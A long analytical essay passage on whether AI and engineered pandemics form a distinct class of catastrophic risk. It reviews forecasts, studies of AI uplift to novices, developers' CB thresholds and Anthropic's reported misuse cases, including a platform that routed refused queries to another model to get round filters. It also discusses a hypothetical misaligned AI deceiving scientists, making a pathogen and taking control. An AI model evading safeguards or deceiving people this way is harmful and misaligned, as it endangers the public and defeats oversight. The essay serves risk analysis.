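Neither group is clearly more credible. Experts know more, but people who already think a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Superforecasters have proved their skill on questions that resolve within a year or two, but that record may be little guide to their accuracy about events in 2100. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for forecasts of biological catastrophe, but stresses that its forecasts may still be wrong.

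The rough agreement between Ord and the Oxford survey is weaker evidence than it appears. Aird warns that many of the people in his database had probably seen each other's estimates or talked to each other at length. Some also had very little confidence in their numbers. The AI researcher Paul Christiano said of his figure for AI, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number."

### Whether each ranking gives the same pair

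Ord and the tournament's experts both put AI first and engineered pandemics second among the named dangers. In the 2008 ranking, by contrast, nanotechnology weapons tied with AI, and engineered pandemics came behind both. Nanotechnology has since lost its place without causing a disaster or being shown to be safe, which suggests that such rankings partly reflect what people currently worry about. The superforecasters put AI first and nuclear war second, and they rated the risk from nuclear war about seven times as high as the risk from engineered pathogens. Fodor's estimates put AI and engineered pandemics even further apart, with extinction from AI 250 times as likely.

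The order also changes when forecasters consider catastrophe instead of extinction. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts gave AI a 12 per cent chance of causing one by 2100, nuclear war 8 per cent and engineered pathogens 3 per cent. Superforecasters gave nuclear war 4 per cent, AI 2.1 per cent and engineered pathogens 0.8 per cent, slightly less than they gave natural ones. Since both groups ranked nuclear war above engineered pathogens, the case for treating engineered pandemics as one of the two greatest dangers depends on believing they are much more likely than nuclear war to cause human extinction, which is the part of Ord's estimate with the least evidence.

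All these forecasts are now several years old, and those about AI are the most outdated. The tournament's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated how quickly AI would improve on other standard tests, the superforecasters by more than the experts.

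This is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for extinction from AI, at least if that figure depended on slow progress. The figure could still be right, because AI could advance quickly and remain under control. There is even less reason to distrust their 0.01 per cent for engineered pathogens, because people can misjudge the speed of one technology and still be right about the dangers of another, unless progress in AI makes a pandemic easier to cause.

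## AI as a cause of engineered pandemics

If AI makes a pandemic easier to cause, that is a reason to group the two risks regardless of the four criteria, even if AI and engineered pathogens are quite unlike each other. Similarly, alcohol and car crashes have almost nothing in common, but anyone who wants fewer crashes has a reason to care about drinking.

AI could contribute to a pandemic by three routes:

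- **Help for people with less skill:** an AI model explains methods and corrects mistakes, so more people become able to make a pathogen.
- **Design tools for experts:** AI trained on biological data lets scientists make things they could not have designed themselves.
- **Misaligned AI that uses biology itself:** an AI system with aims of its own gets people or machines to make a pathogen for it.

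### Nielsen's argument about power

Nielsen makes the most general case for this link in his 2025 essay on existential risk from superintelligence. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligent system to design a deadly virus and help release it. Nielsen thinks that training systems to refuse such requests is an unstable protection. Developers all want AI that understands the world as well as possible, but people disagree about which truths are too dangerous to share. Armies and open-source groups would set different limits from companies that sell chatbots, and anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals.

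He also argues that people can't have the benefits of deep understanding without the dangers. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and much of modern medicine, but it helped lead to nuclear weapons too. A superintelligence would speed up both beneficial and dangerous discoveries and put the results within reach of people who now lack the expertise. He therefore puts the power AI gives people ahead of the question of whether AI can be controlled, and he worries that people who find a rogue AI implausible will dismiss the dangers of AI altogether.

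Nielsen accepts that societies usually fix problems as they appear, and he expects this to work well for AI in the short term. But he fears that a very capable system will uncover dangerous technologies faster than institutions can respond. That risk depends on whether such technologies exist and whether defenders with the same AI could keep up. Control may also matter more than he allows. If a few careful owners could reliably control a superintelligence, they could refuse to help the cultist, but if nobody could control it, rules about who may use it would achieve little.

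### What written tests show

Most of the evidence about current AI systems comes from written tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model in the test's original study, OpenAI's o3 from early 2025, outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialities.

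Newer models also do well on a related test on human pathogens. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), every model scored above the human experts' reference level, with scores from 48.3 to 61 per cent. These scores are better than they sound, because in the version of the test that Zhang and colleagues used, each question has four to ten statements and the model has to identify all the true ones. Guessing would succeed once in 16 times with four statements and once in 1,024 times with ten.

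A high score measures a model's knowledge, but not what a person could do with its help. To measure that, Zhang and colleagues gave difficult biology problems to people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Ten participants with no scientific background answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks either with AI or with only the internet. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

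Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the AI models often did better alone than with a novice, so the participants were not using them as effectively as possible. About 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study was small and took place entirely on computers, and the participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

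### A trial in a real laboratory

The largest laboratory trial tested whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do, according to one of the people behind it, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026). For the trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

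Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This is no evidence that AI helped, and only weak evidence that it didn't, since one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The confidence interval for the ratio between them runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had chosen the size of the trial expecting about 19 per cent to succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it.

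The AI group did better on other measures. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They made this calculation after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

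### Why the tests and the trial disagree

Zhang and colleagues found much more benefit than the laboratory trial did, but not because they used newer AI. Both studies used models from about the middle of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

Tacit knowledge is probably part of the explanation. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone than by reading. Hong and colleagues also point out that the questions in written tests come from experts, who use the correct technical terms. A novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

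The models also made mistakes. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, with colleagues from the biosecurity group SecureBio and from RAND) re-examined one of the tasks. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose materials from a list and a method for combining them. In the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 then completed the task, so a lack of practical skill seemed to have stopped the rest.

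But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials as well as right ones, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. That is a success rate of 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for all 56. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

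If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan and 41 per cent had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been more careful in the lab, and it covers only one task. Still, the trial now looks like a poor guide to what novices could do with current models. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns biosecurity professionals against relying too heavily on laboratory inexperience for protection.

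Neither study tested trained biologists. AI seems likely to help them more than it helps beginners, so a trial of novices could find almost no effect while the danger from more skilled people was growing. But even a large effect on laboratory success would not measure pandemic risk, which also depends on motive, access to materials and the chance that somebody would stop the attack. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

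### Viruses designed with AI

Chatbots mostly help people use existing knowledge. Biological design tools, which are AI models trained on data such as genetic sequences or protein structures, can also generate designs not found in nature. In September 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used models trained on genomes to design complete, working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, and the scientists hope similar ones could treat antibiotic-resistant infections. They based the work on a small, well-studied virus and tested about 300 designs, of which 16 worked. They had excluded viruses that infect people from the models' training data.

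Guerra treats the recent creation of novel viruses with AI as a warning. The work shows that AI can design a working viral genome, but not that it could design a virus capable of causing a pandemic. The scientists could test their designs on bacteria and quickly find the 5 per cent that worked. Someone designing a human virus would have no comparable way to find out how it spread or how ill it made people. The designs also started from a known virus, which fits Kaelber's view of what current tools can do.

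*AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, gives another well-known example, in which researchers ran a drug-discovery model in reverse and got 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. These molecules were only designs on a computer. Toxic molecules also cannot spread from person to person, so this result is evidence about chemical weapons more than about pandemics.

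Biological design tools have so far been hard for non-specialists to use. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents can carry out the first steps of using them, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. The paper recommends testing how well agents can design things with these tools. If agents become good at this, a less skilled person could use an expert's design tools as well as a chatbot's explanations.

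### Developers' thresholds

AI companies use test results to decide how much protection a model needs. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It called this a precaution, because it could no longer rule out the danger based on its tests. OpenAI made a similar decision about its ChatGPT agent two months later.

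Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. In the system card for Mythos 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 abilities but judges that it falls short of CB-2. The company calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thinks that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty, and gives only vetted users direct access to it.

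Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with almost all biology questions blocked. Most people who ask about biology are students, patients or scientists, so the company gave up a lot of legitimate use. This suggests that it could not reliably separate dangerous questions from harmless ones.

These decisions do not prove that the models would help a real attacker. A cautious company might apply the CB-1 label, which describes what a model could do, long before anyone could demonstrate the effect in a laboratory. The companies also judge their own products. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the evidence for the Mythos 5.1 decision, notes that this evidence depends heavily on labour-intensive tests with people. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the group knew of dated from May 2026. If models improve every few months and the tests are slow, a company may have to decide before it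 has good evidence.

### Anthropic's five cases

Some evidence now comes from real users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons:

- Virologists used a platform that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions. One request was for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on a mosquito-borne virus, which a military institute was to carry out. Anthropic's filter blocked the request, but the platform's developers had built a way to send refused questions to a competitor's model. They regained access within days of being banned.
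- A researcher spent several weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company thinks their help was mainly clerical.
- A customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on poxviruses in about an hour. The application concerned weakening a virus, so the filters did not block it.
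- In the last two cases, researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely without interference from the filters. They described most of the work as medical, but one told Claude to keep certain substances vague in progress reports.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and says that the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. But in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries. The same experiments could serve a weapons programme or a vaccine programme, and some of the researchers may not know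 which they are working for. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet programme believed their research was basic or defensive.

The users were all working scientists, so the cases show little about whether AI can turn a novice into a threat. They are better evidence that trained people find AI useful for sensitive research and will go to some trouble to get access to it. Only the three cases involving viruses are directly relevant to pandemics. A wider search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

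### A misaligned AI that used biology

There is no known case of an AI system trying to make a pathogen for its own purposes. Some argue that one might, because people could interfere with its plans and a pandemic could remove or weaken them. The system would need to design a pathogen and get somebody to make it. It might hire laboratories or mislead scientists about the purpose of their work, as the Soviet programme did, though that programme had a state to keep its secrets.

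What an AI can do alone is a better guide to this danger than how well novices perform with its help. The finding that models often did better without a novice is therefore less reassuring here than it is for misuse. But an AI that still needed people to keep it running would have a reason not to kill them all, and one that no longer needed them might have other ways to take control, such as through robots or the infrastructure it already managed. A misaligned AI could use a biological weapon, but it would not necessarily choose to.

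Training a model to refuse dangerous requests offers little protection if the model itself is the attacker. Disease monitoring, respirators and checks on DNA orders could still help, because they do not depend on who is behind the attack.

### Forecasts of the yearly risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. The respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 in 2028, and how various advances in AI would change that chance. Later in 2025, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 experts and superforecasters before the results of the laboratory trial were known, and 65 of them again afterwards, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict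 Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model to estimate the risk of an epidemic caused by an attacker acting alone.

| Source | Assumption | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | None about AI | 0.3% |
| | AI matches a top team of virologists on the written test | 1.5% |
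| | AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| | The same, with AI safeguards and checks on DNA orders | 0.4% |
| Parry and colleagues | Before the trial results | 0.3% |
| | After the trial results | 0.2% |
| | A future trial finds that AI raises success fivefold | 0.7% |
| GovAI, lone attackers only | Without the extra AI help | 0.15% |
| | AI helps many more science graduates make viruses and plan attacks | 1.0% |

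All three sources treat AI as a possible cause of a large share of the risk. If the risk rises from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent, the increase makes up four-fifths of the new total. GovAI's increase is equivalent to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies that an average epidemic of this kind would kill about 1.4 million people (12,000 ÷ 0.0085).

Most participants in the first survey thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then found that o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' estimate should have risen to 1.5 per cent, but the people Parry and colleagues surveyed later that year still gave a median of 0.3 per cent. Although they were different people answering a slightly different question, the gap suggests that forecasters were more alarmed by AI's success on a written test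 when it seemed years away than after it had happened.

The forecasters also overestimated what AI could do in a laboratory. Their median forecast was that 27 per cent of the novices with AI would complete the central tasks, about five times the share who did. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the result and superforecasters' were the closest. These errors are a reason to treat the experts' estimates of the risk with caution, although the trial tested only one of the steps that lead to an epidemic.

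The threshold of 100,000 deaths is also far below a global catastrophe. Covid killed more than a hundred times as many people. AI could make epidemics above this threshold five times as likely without raising the risk of human extinction as much, especially if it mainly helped people copy familiar viruses.

### The case that present protections are enough

The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina takes a moderately sceptical view in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026). She accepts that AI speeds up reading, design and planning, which used to take years of training. But she stresses that people will still have to grow and handle dangerous pathogens for the foreseeable future, and that AI helps much less with equipment, practical skill and the time needed for repeated experiments. She also thinks it is very hard to make a virus both highly contagious and highly lethal. AI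 could also help defenders by working out the make-up of a new virus and speeding up vaccines.

Jetelina's point about physical work is the strongest of these, and the laboratory trial supports it, at least for novices using 2025 models. The trade-off between contagion and lethality is more reassuring about extinction than about a global catastrophe, since a virus could kill hundreds of millions of people without being as deadly as Ebola. Jetelina still considers the danger real. She describes the people in the five cases as "already trying to use AI to do harm", which is more than Anthropic claims.

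Quite a few scientists think that present measures are sufficient, according to MIT Technology Review. Experts in the 2025 survey thought that stronger safeguards than those now in place could remove most of the added risk. In their most reassuring scenario, developers kept the weights of the best models private and protected the models against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and large economies required DNA suppliers to check their customers and orders. Currently, good open-weight models follow within months, and US federal law does not require these checks.

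Keeping a model's weights private is not complete protection either. Anthropic says developers can train a new model to imitate a leading one, which may give it dangerous abilities in biology without the original's safeguards. This can happen even when the copied conversations contain little biology. The physician Céline Gounder adds that the company blocked the suspicious users voluntarily and that no law would have required it to (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Someone who believes the risk is low today therefore has to rely mostly on the difficulty of the laboratory work.

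### Counting the same risk twice

If AI causes some of the risk from engineered pandemics, the two probabilities are not independent. Ord gives a 50 per cent chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century. Suppose, for illustration, that the existential risk from engineered pandemics is 5.6 per cent if they do and 1 per cent if they do not. The average is 3.3 per cent, which is Ord's figure, and AI would be responsible for 2.3 of those percentage points, or about 70 per cent of the risk. Someone who became certain that such AI was coming should then raise their estimate for pandemics to 5.6 per cent, even if they had learned nothing new about biology.

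The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. If AI is an important cause of biological risk, their estimate of a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction by engineered pathogens may therefore be too low.

The same disaster can also appear twice in a table of risks. A pandemic started by a misaligned AI could go under either heading, and so could one started by a terrorist with an AI model's help. If Ord's 10 per cent for AI and 3.3 per cent for engineered pandemics had no scenarios in common, the chance of one or the other would be 13.3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if every pandemic scenario were also an AI scenario. Overlap therefore changes the total fairly little, but it could make a large difference to whether engineered pandemics look like a separate risk, because with complete overlap they would be one form of AI risk.

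AI probably accounts for some of the risk of engineered pandemics, but not all of it. State weapons programmes and laboratory escapes were dangerous long before capable AI models existed, and would remain so if AI development stopped tomorrow. Even where AI is a cause, it may not be the only cause. If an attack requires both advice from an AI model and DNA from a supplier, either the AI company or the supplier could prevent it by refusing to help. The whole risk of that attack therefore depends on both AI and biotechnology.

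## Whether the criteria pick out these two technologies and no others

AI's role in causing pandemics is a reason to consider the two dangers together, but it doesn't show that they form a special class. They do so only if the four criteria fit both technologies and exclude most others.

The table below applies the criteria to contagious engineered pathogens, the misuse of obedient AI, misaligned AI, and five other technologies that people have feared. Molecular nanotechnology would build objects by controlling exactly where molecules go. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. Harm counts as irreversible if people could not stop it or could not repair the damage, whatever its size.

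| Technology | Self-replication | Falling cost of access | Offence dominance | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | Yes | Doubtful: DNA is cheap, but skill is scarce | Yes | Doubtful: people have stopped some diseases but not others |
| AI misuse | Doubtful: only if the attack itself spreads, as a virus does | Yes | Doubtful: likely in biology, unclear in computer security | Doubtful: depends on what the user does |
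| Misaligned AI | Doubtful: models have copied themselves only under easy conditions | Doubtful: the best systems cost more each year, but others soon match them | Doubtful: there is no outside attacker | Yes, if it takes control |
| Nuclear weapons | No | No | Yes | Doubtful: survivors can rebuild cities |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Doubtful: its weapons need not copy themselves | Yes, if it works | Doubtful: it could make defences too | Doubtful: depends on what people make |
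| Gene drives | Yes | Yes | No | Doubtful: a drive may spread widely, but only for a time |
| Cyberweapons (worms) | Yes | Yes | Doubtful: some organisations fix flaws much faster than others | No |
| Solar geoengineering | No | Doubtful: affordable for a state, not for most individuals | Doubtful: one country could cool the planet, but others could intervene | No |

Gene drives come surprisingly close to meeting the criteria. Esvelt (2018), in *Editing Genomes Wisely*, calls them accessible and self-replicating, and notes that a person acting alone could in principle release one. But he considers them unlikely to be physically dangerous, because they spread slowly and are easy to detect by sequencing. A drive takes at least 15 generations to become even a thousand times more common, or nearly four centuries in humans. Biologists could also release a second drive to replace the first.

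Solar geoengineering fits the criteria least well. The particles would fall out of the air within a year or two, although any warming they had offset would then return quickly. Bostrom advises against forms of it that would let random individuals drastically alter the climate. But he also sees it as a possible protection, because he says that global warming could threaten civilisation only on assumptions that may have to include geoengineering not working.

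### Four ways to combine the criteria

If a technology must clearly meet all four criteria, none qualifies, not even engineered pathogens. If doubtful scores also count as passes, engineered pathogens, both kinds of AI danger and nanotechnology qualify, while the other four technologies each clearly fail at least one criterion. This second result is the best one for the criteria, and it closely matches Joy's original grouping of genetics, robotics and nanotechnology. But misaligned AI passes with doubtful scores on three of the four criteria, and nanotechnology qualifies alongside the two technologies the criteria were meant to pick out.

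If meeting any one criterion is enough, every technology in the table except solar geoengineering qualifies. So do many things outside the table. Rabbits replicate, for example, and lead from old petrol is still in the soil. AI always qualifies under this reading, but so do far too many other things for qualifying to justify exceptional restraint.

A third possibility is what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family resemblance. He pointed out that games have no single feature in common, but each shares some features with others. If a clear yes counts as one point and a doubtful score as half a point, engineered pathogens get 3 points. AI misuse, misaligned AI, nanotechnology, gene drives and worms all get 2.5, nuclear weapons get 1.5 and geoengineering gets 1. A cut-off of 3 excludes AI, and any cut-off low enough to admit AI also admits gene drives and worms.

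Changing one score changes this result. Someone who finds the 2026 experiments on self-copying convincing could give misaligned AI a clear yes for self-replication, which would raise it to 3 points. A cut-off of 3 would then select only engineered pathogens and misaligned AI, and would leave out AI misuse. So the criteria can produce the pairing, but only if misaligned AI counts as clearly self-replicating, which is disputed.

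These three readings ignore how much harm a technology can do, which is why worms and gene drives score so well. The fourth reading includes it by multiplying the criteria into an expected harm:

expected harm per year = attempts or accidents per year × chance that defences fail × loss when they do

Falling costs raise the first factor and offence dominance raises the second. Self-replication and irreversibility raise the third by making the damage larger and longer-lasting. But a technology that lacks one of these features can still have a large expected harm, because other things affect the same factors. For example, nuclear weapons do not self-replicate, but states have built more than 12,000 of them.

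*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites a model in which a war between Russia and the United States kills more than five billion people, mostly through famine, though another team predicts a milder effect on the climate. If the five-billion figure is right and such a war has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected toll is five million deaths a year. An engineered pandemic that killed 100 million people would need a 1 in 20 chance each year to match that.

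On this reading, gene drives and worms probably don't qualify, but nuclear weapons do. Nuclear weapons might not qualify either if the loss includes all future generations, because a small chance of extinction could then outweigh a much larger chance of a war that humanity survives. AI qualifies only if people accept a fairly high estimate of the chance that it takes control. Which technologies qualify now depends on estimates like Ord's, and those technologies need not have any features in common.

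### How nanotechnology left the list

Nanotechnology used to be much more prominent in discussions of existential risk, but hardly anyone now names it alongside AI and engineered pandemics, although it passes the lenient version of the first test. The abstract of *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) named "nanotech systems and machine intelligence" as examples of radically transforming technologies, but not biotechnology. Bostrom (2009) included designer viruses among the century's worst dangers, but also warned that nanotechnology might produce weapons far more powerful than hydrogen bombs. In the 2008 Oxford survey, nanotechnology weapons tied with AI.

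The most famous fear about nanotechnology was "grey goo", a swarm of tiny machines that would consume living things to copy themselves. Drexler raised the possibility in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler (2004) called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article for Times Higher Education. He and Chris Phoenix had argued that manufacturing would be simpler and more efficient without self-replicating machines. Drexler still thought that advanced nanotechnology raised serious concerns.

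His later designs still included some self-replication, in the form of desktop factories that could build more factories. He calculated that such a production system could double its equipment in under three hours. At that rate, one factory could become 1,024 in little more than a day. But the factories would not spread through the wild like a virus, because somebody would have to supply them with materials. The main danger was that they would make weapons cheap.

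*Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, a 2015 review by the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), found no scientific consensus on whether the technology was possible. In a 2006 report, the US National Academy of Sciences had identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not consider them a reliable basis for prediction. Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive. According to Open Philanthropy, Drexler said that grey goo could not arise by accident. Open Philanthropy concluded that the technology "does not yet pose a significant risk". The specialists it consulted thought that anyone watching the field closely would be very unlikely to be surprised, unless a government developed it in secret.

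Later estimates were still very uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reports that the researcher Ben Snodin gave a 20 to 70 per cent chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible in principle, and a 4 or 5 per cent chance that it arrives by 2040. 80,000 Hours still "sometimes" recommends working on these risks, because wide access to the technology could let many people make things as destructive as nuclear weapons. Snodin estimated that the equivalent of only one full-time person was working on nanotechnology strategy in 2022.

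The criteria explain part of this decline. Drexler's change of mind about self-replicating machines weakened the case on the first criterion, but nobody had shown that the technology was impossible, and its weapons would still be dangerous. The main reasons for the decline were that the technology seemed distant and that people expected a warning before it arrived. These are good reasons to work on something else first, but neither is among the four criteria. Mirror life does not exist yet either and may be decades away, but scientists organised against it, partly because some of them had hoped to make it and could see how someone might.

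Attention probably shifted for other reasons too. In *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, MichaelA dates the decline in attention to about 2010 and says there had been little public discussion of the reasons. A commenter pointed out that Drexler, who had done a large share of the work on the subject, had since turned to AI. In a field that small, one person's change of interest can make a danger seem to have gone away.

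Nanotechnology could return to the list through AI. MichaelA noted in 2021 that people who worry about AI still often mentioned nanotechnology as a tool an AI system might use. Snodin's *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* puts the chance of advanced nanotechnology within a couple of decades at only 1 or 2 per cent without transformative AI. His estimate for 2040 is more than twice as high, presumably because it includes the possibility that AI speeds up the research. AI has advanced very quickly since 2022, so someone who accepted his reasoning then should probably give a higher figure now.

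### The argument from scope

Yudkowsky and Soares use a simpler criterion, which they call scope. In *Are you anti-technology?*, they distinguish gambling with your own life from gambling with your customers' lives, then with the lives of innocent bystanders, and finally with "the entire human species." They would let informed volunteers take their own risks, and they accept some harm to bystanders, as with London's coal smoke. So they object to superintelligent AI both because most people never agreed to the risk and because nobody would be left to recover from it.

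Yudkowsky and Soares add that the gamble is worse when the field is "woefully immature" and the odds are awful. The odds have to matter, because scope alone would rule out almost anything with an imaginable chance of destroying the world. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions estimates of the chance that an American particle collider would cause a catastrophe, ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million. The collider has run since 2000. For Yudkowsky and Soares, AI differs because it combines equally large stakes with a high probability of losing.

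The scope criterion easily excludes gene drives, computer worms and solar geoengineering. It explains grouping engineered pandemics with AI only if such a pandemic could also endanger the whole human species, and the evidence for that is mixed.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND describes how a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician examined whether an AI could deliberately cause human extinction. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered nuclear war, pathogens and climate change as possible means. They judged that even detonating all the world's nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, but that pathogens were a plausible threat. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that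 had isolated themselves.

The team thinks that ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, but that industry could make enough of much stronger greenhouse gases to leave nowhere habitable. If that is right, parts of the chemical industry could meet the scope criterion. Hardly anyone calls them an exceptional technology, again because such a catastrophe is unlikely, as nobody has a reason to produce so much of these gases.

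Vermeer's pandemic scenario depends on an AI that deliberately kills the survivors. Without one, the familiar obstacles to extinction by disease remain. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly thinks that pathogens are most plausible as a cause of extinction when combined with other disasters, and says that losing control of a very capable AI is the scenario most directly linked to extinction. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that an AI in control would not need to hurry, because it could have billions of years to carry out its plans. If scope means extinction, it therefore supports an exception for AI much more clearly than one for engineered pandemics, and mirror life may also qualify.

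Lowering the threshold brings in pandemics, but also other dangers such as nuclear war. The five billion deaths in the nuclear model are about 60 per cent of the world's population, four times Bostrom's threshold for devastation. A threshold of 90 per cent would exclude that war and could include an extreme pandemic, but it needs an independent justification. The best one is probably that civilisation might never recover from losing so many people, but there is little evidence for or against this.

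### What AI has that biology lacks

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it adopted extinction as an objective, gained control of the necessary physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding its actions, and kept operating after society collapsed. A pathogen has no objectives and cannot persuade anyone. A human attacker could do some of these things but would probably die, or lose the means to continue, along with everyone else.

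AI is also much more general than any pathogen. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three routes from AI to global catastrophe: more powerful warfare, faster progress in other dangerous sciences, and loss of control. One AI system could therefore increase the danger from several technologies in the table, by writing worms, designing pathogens or speeding up nanotechnology. The same system could also help defenders find software flaws and develop vaccines. Restraining the most capable AI models therefore affects nearly every field that uses them, rather than the single line of research affected by restraining a dangerous virology experiment.

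Restraining AI would mean giving up some of its economic benefits. Vermeer rejects a shutdown for this reason, saying that it makes sense only to people who do not care much about what AI can provide. He is right to count the benefits, but his claim goes too far, because someone could value them highly and still think the danger outweighed them.

Biotechnology as a whole is also enormously beneficial, which is a good reason to keep the exception narrow. Bostrom thinks it can make sense to give up "particularly perilous directions of advancement". Avoiding making a pathogen more contagious or creating a mirror bacterium doesn't require giving up insulin or cancer research.

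Gene drives show how narrow a restriction can be, because the dispute over them is about particular designs and places rather than genetics as a whole. Science News' *Current CRISPR gene drives are too strong for outdoor use, studies warn* describes a 2017 simulation in which a few stray animals could carry a standard drive into new territory. The first draft of that study, *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, said that nobody should develop or field-test standard drives in regions where the target species lives. That would still have allowed drives designed to fade out after a few generations. The published version dropped this advice and said that self-spreading drives are best suited to uses, such as malaria prevention, that aim to affect every wild population of the species. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Gene Drives* opposes extreme caution, partly because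 a drive in mosquitoes could cheaply end malaria and save more than 600,000 lives a year.

An exception for AI could also be narrow. Someone who wants to stop the development of superintelligence need not object to software that analyzes medical scans. But the forbidden experiments in biology have few uses outside research, while companies want the most capable general models because they can do so many kinds of work. A rule against those models would restrict a large part of what the industry hopes to sell, even though it would cover only a small part of AI research.

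## Principled criteria or one community's priorities

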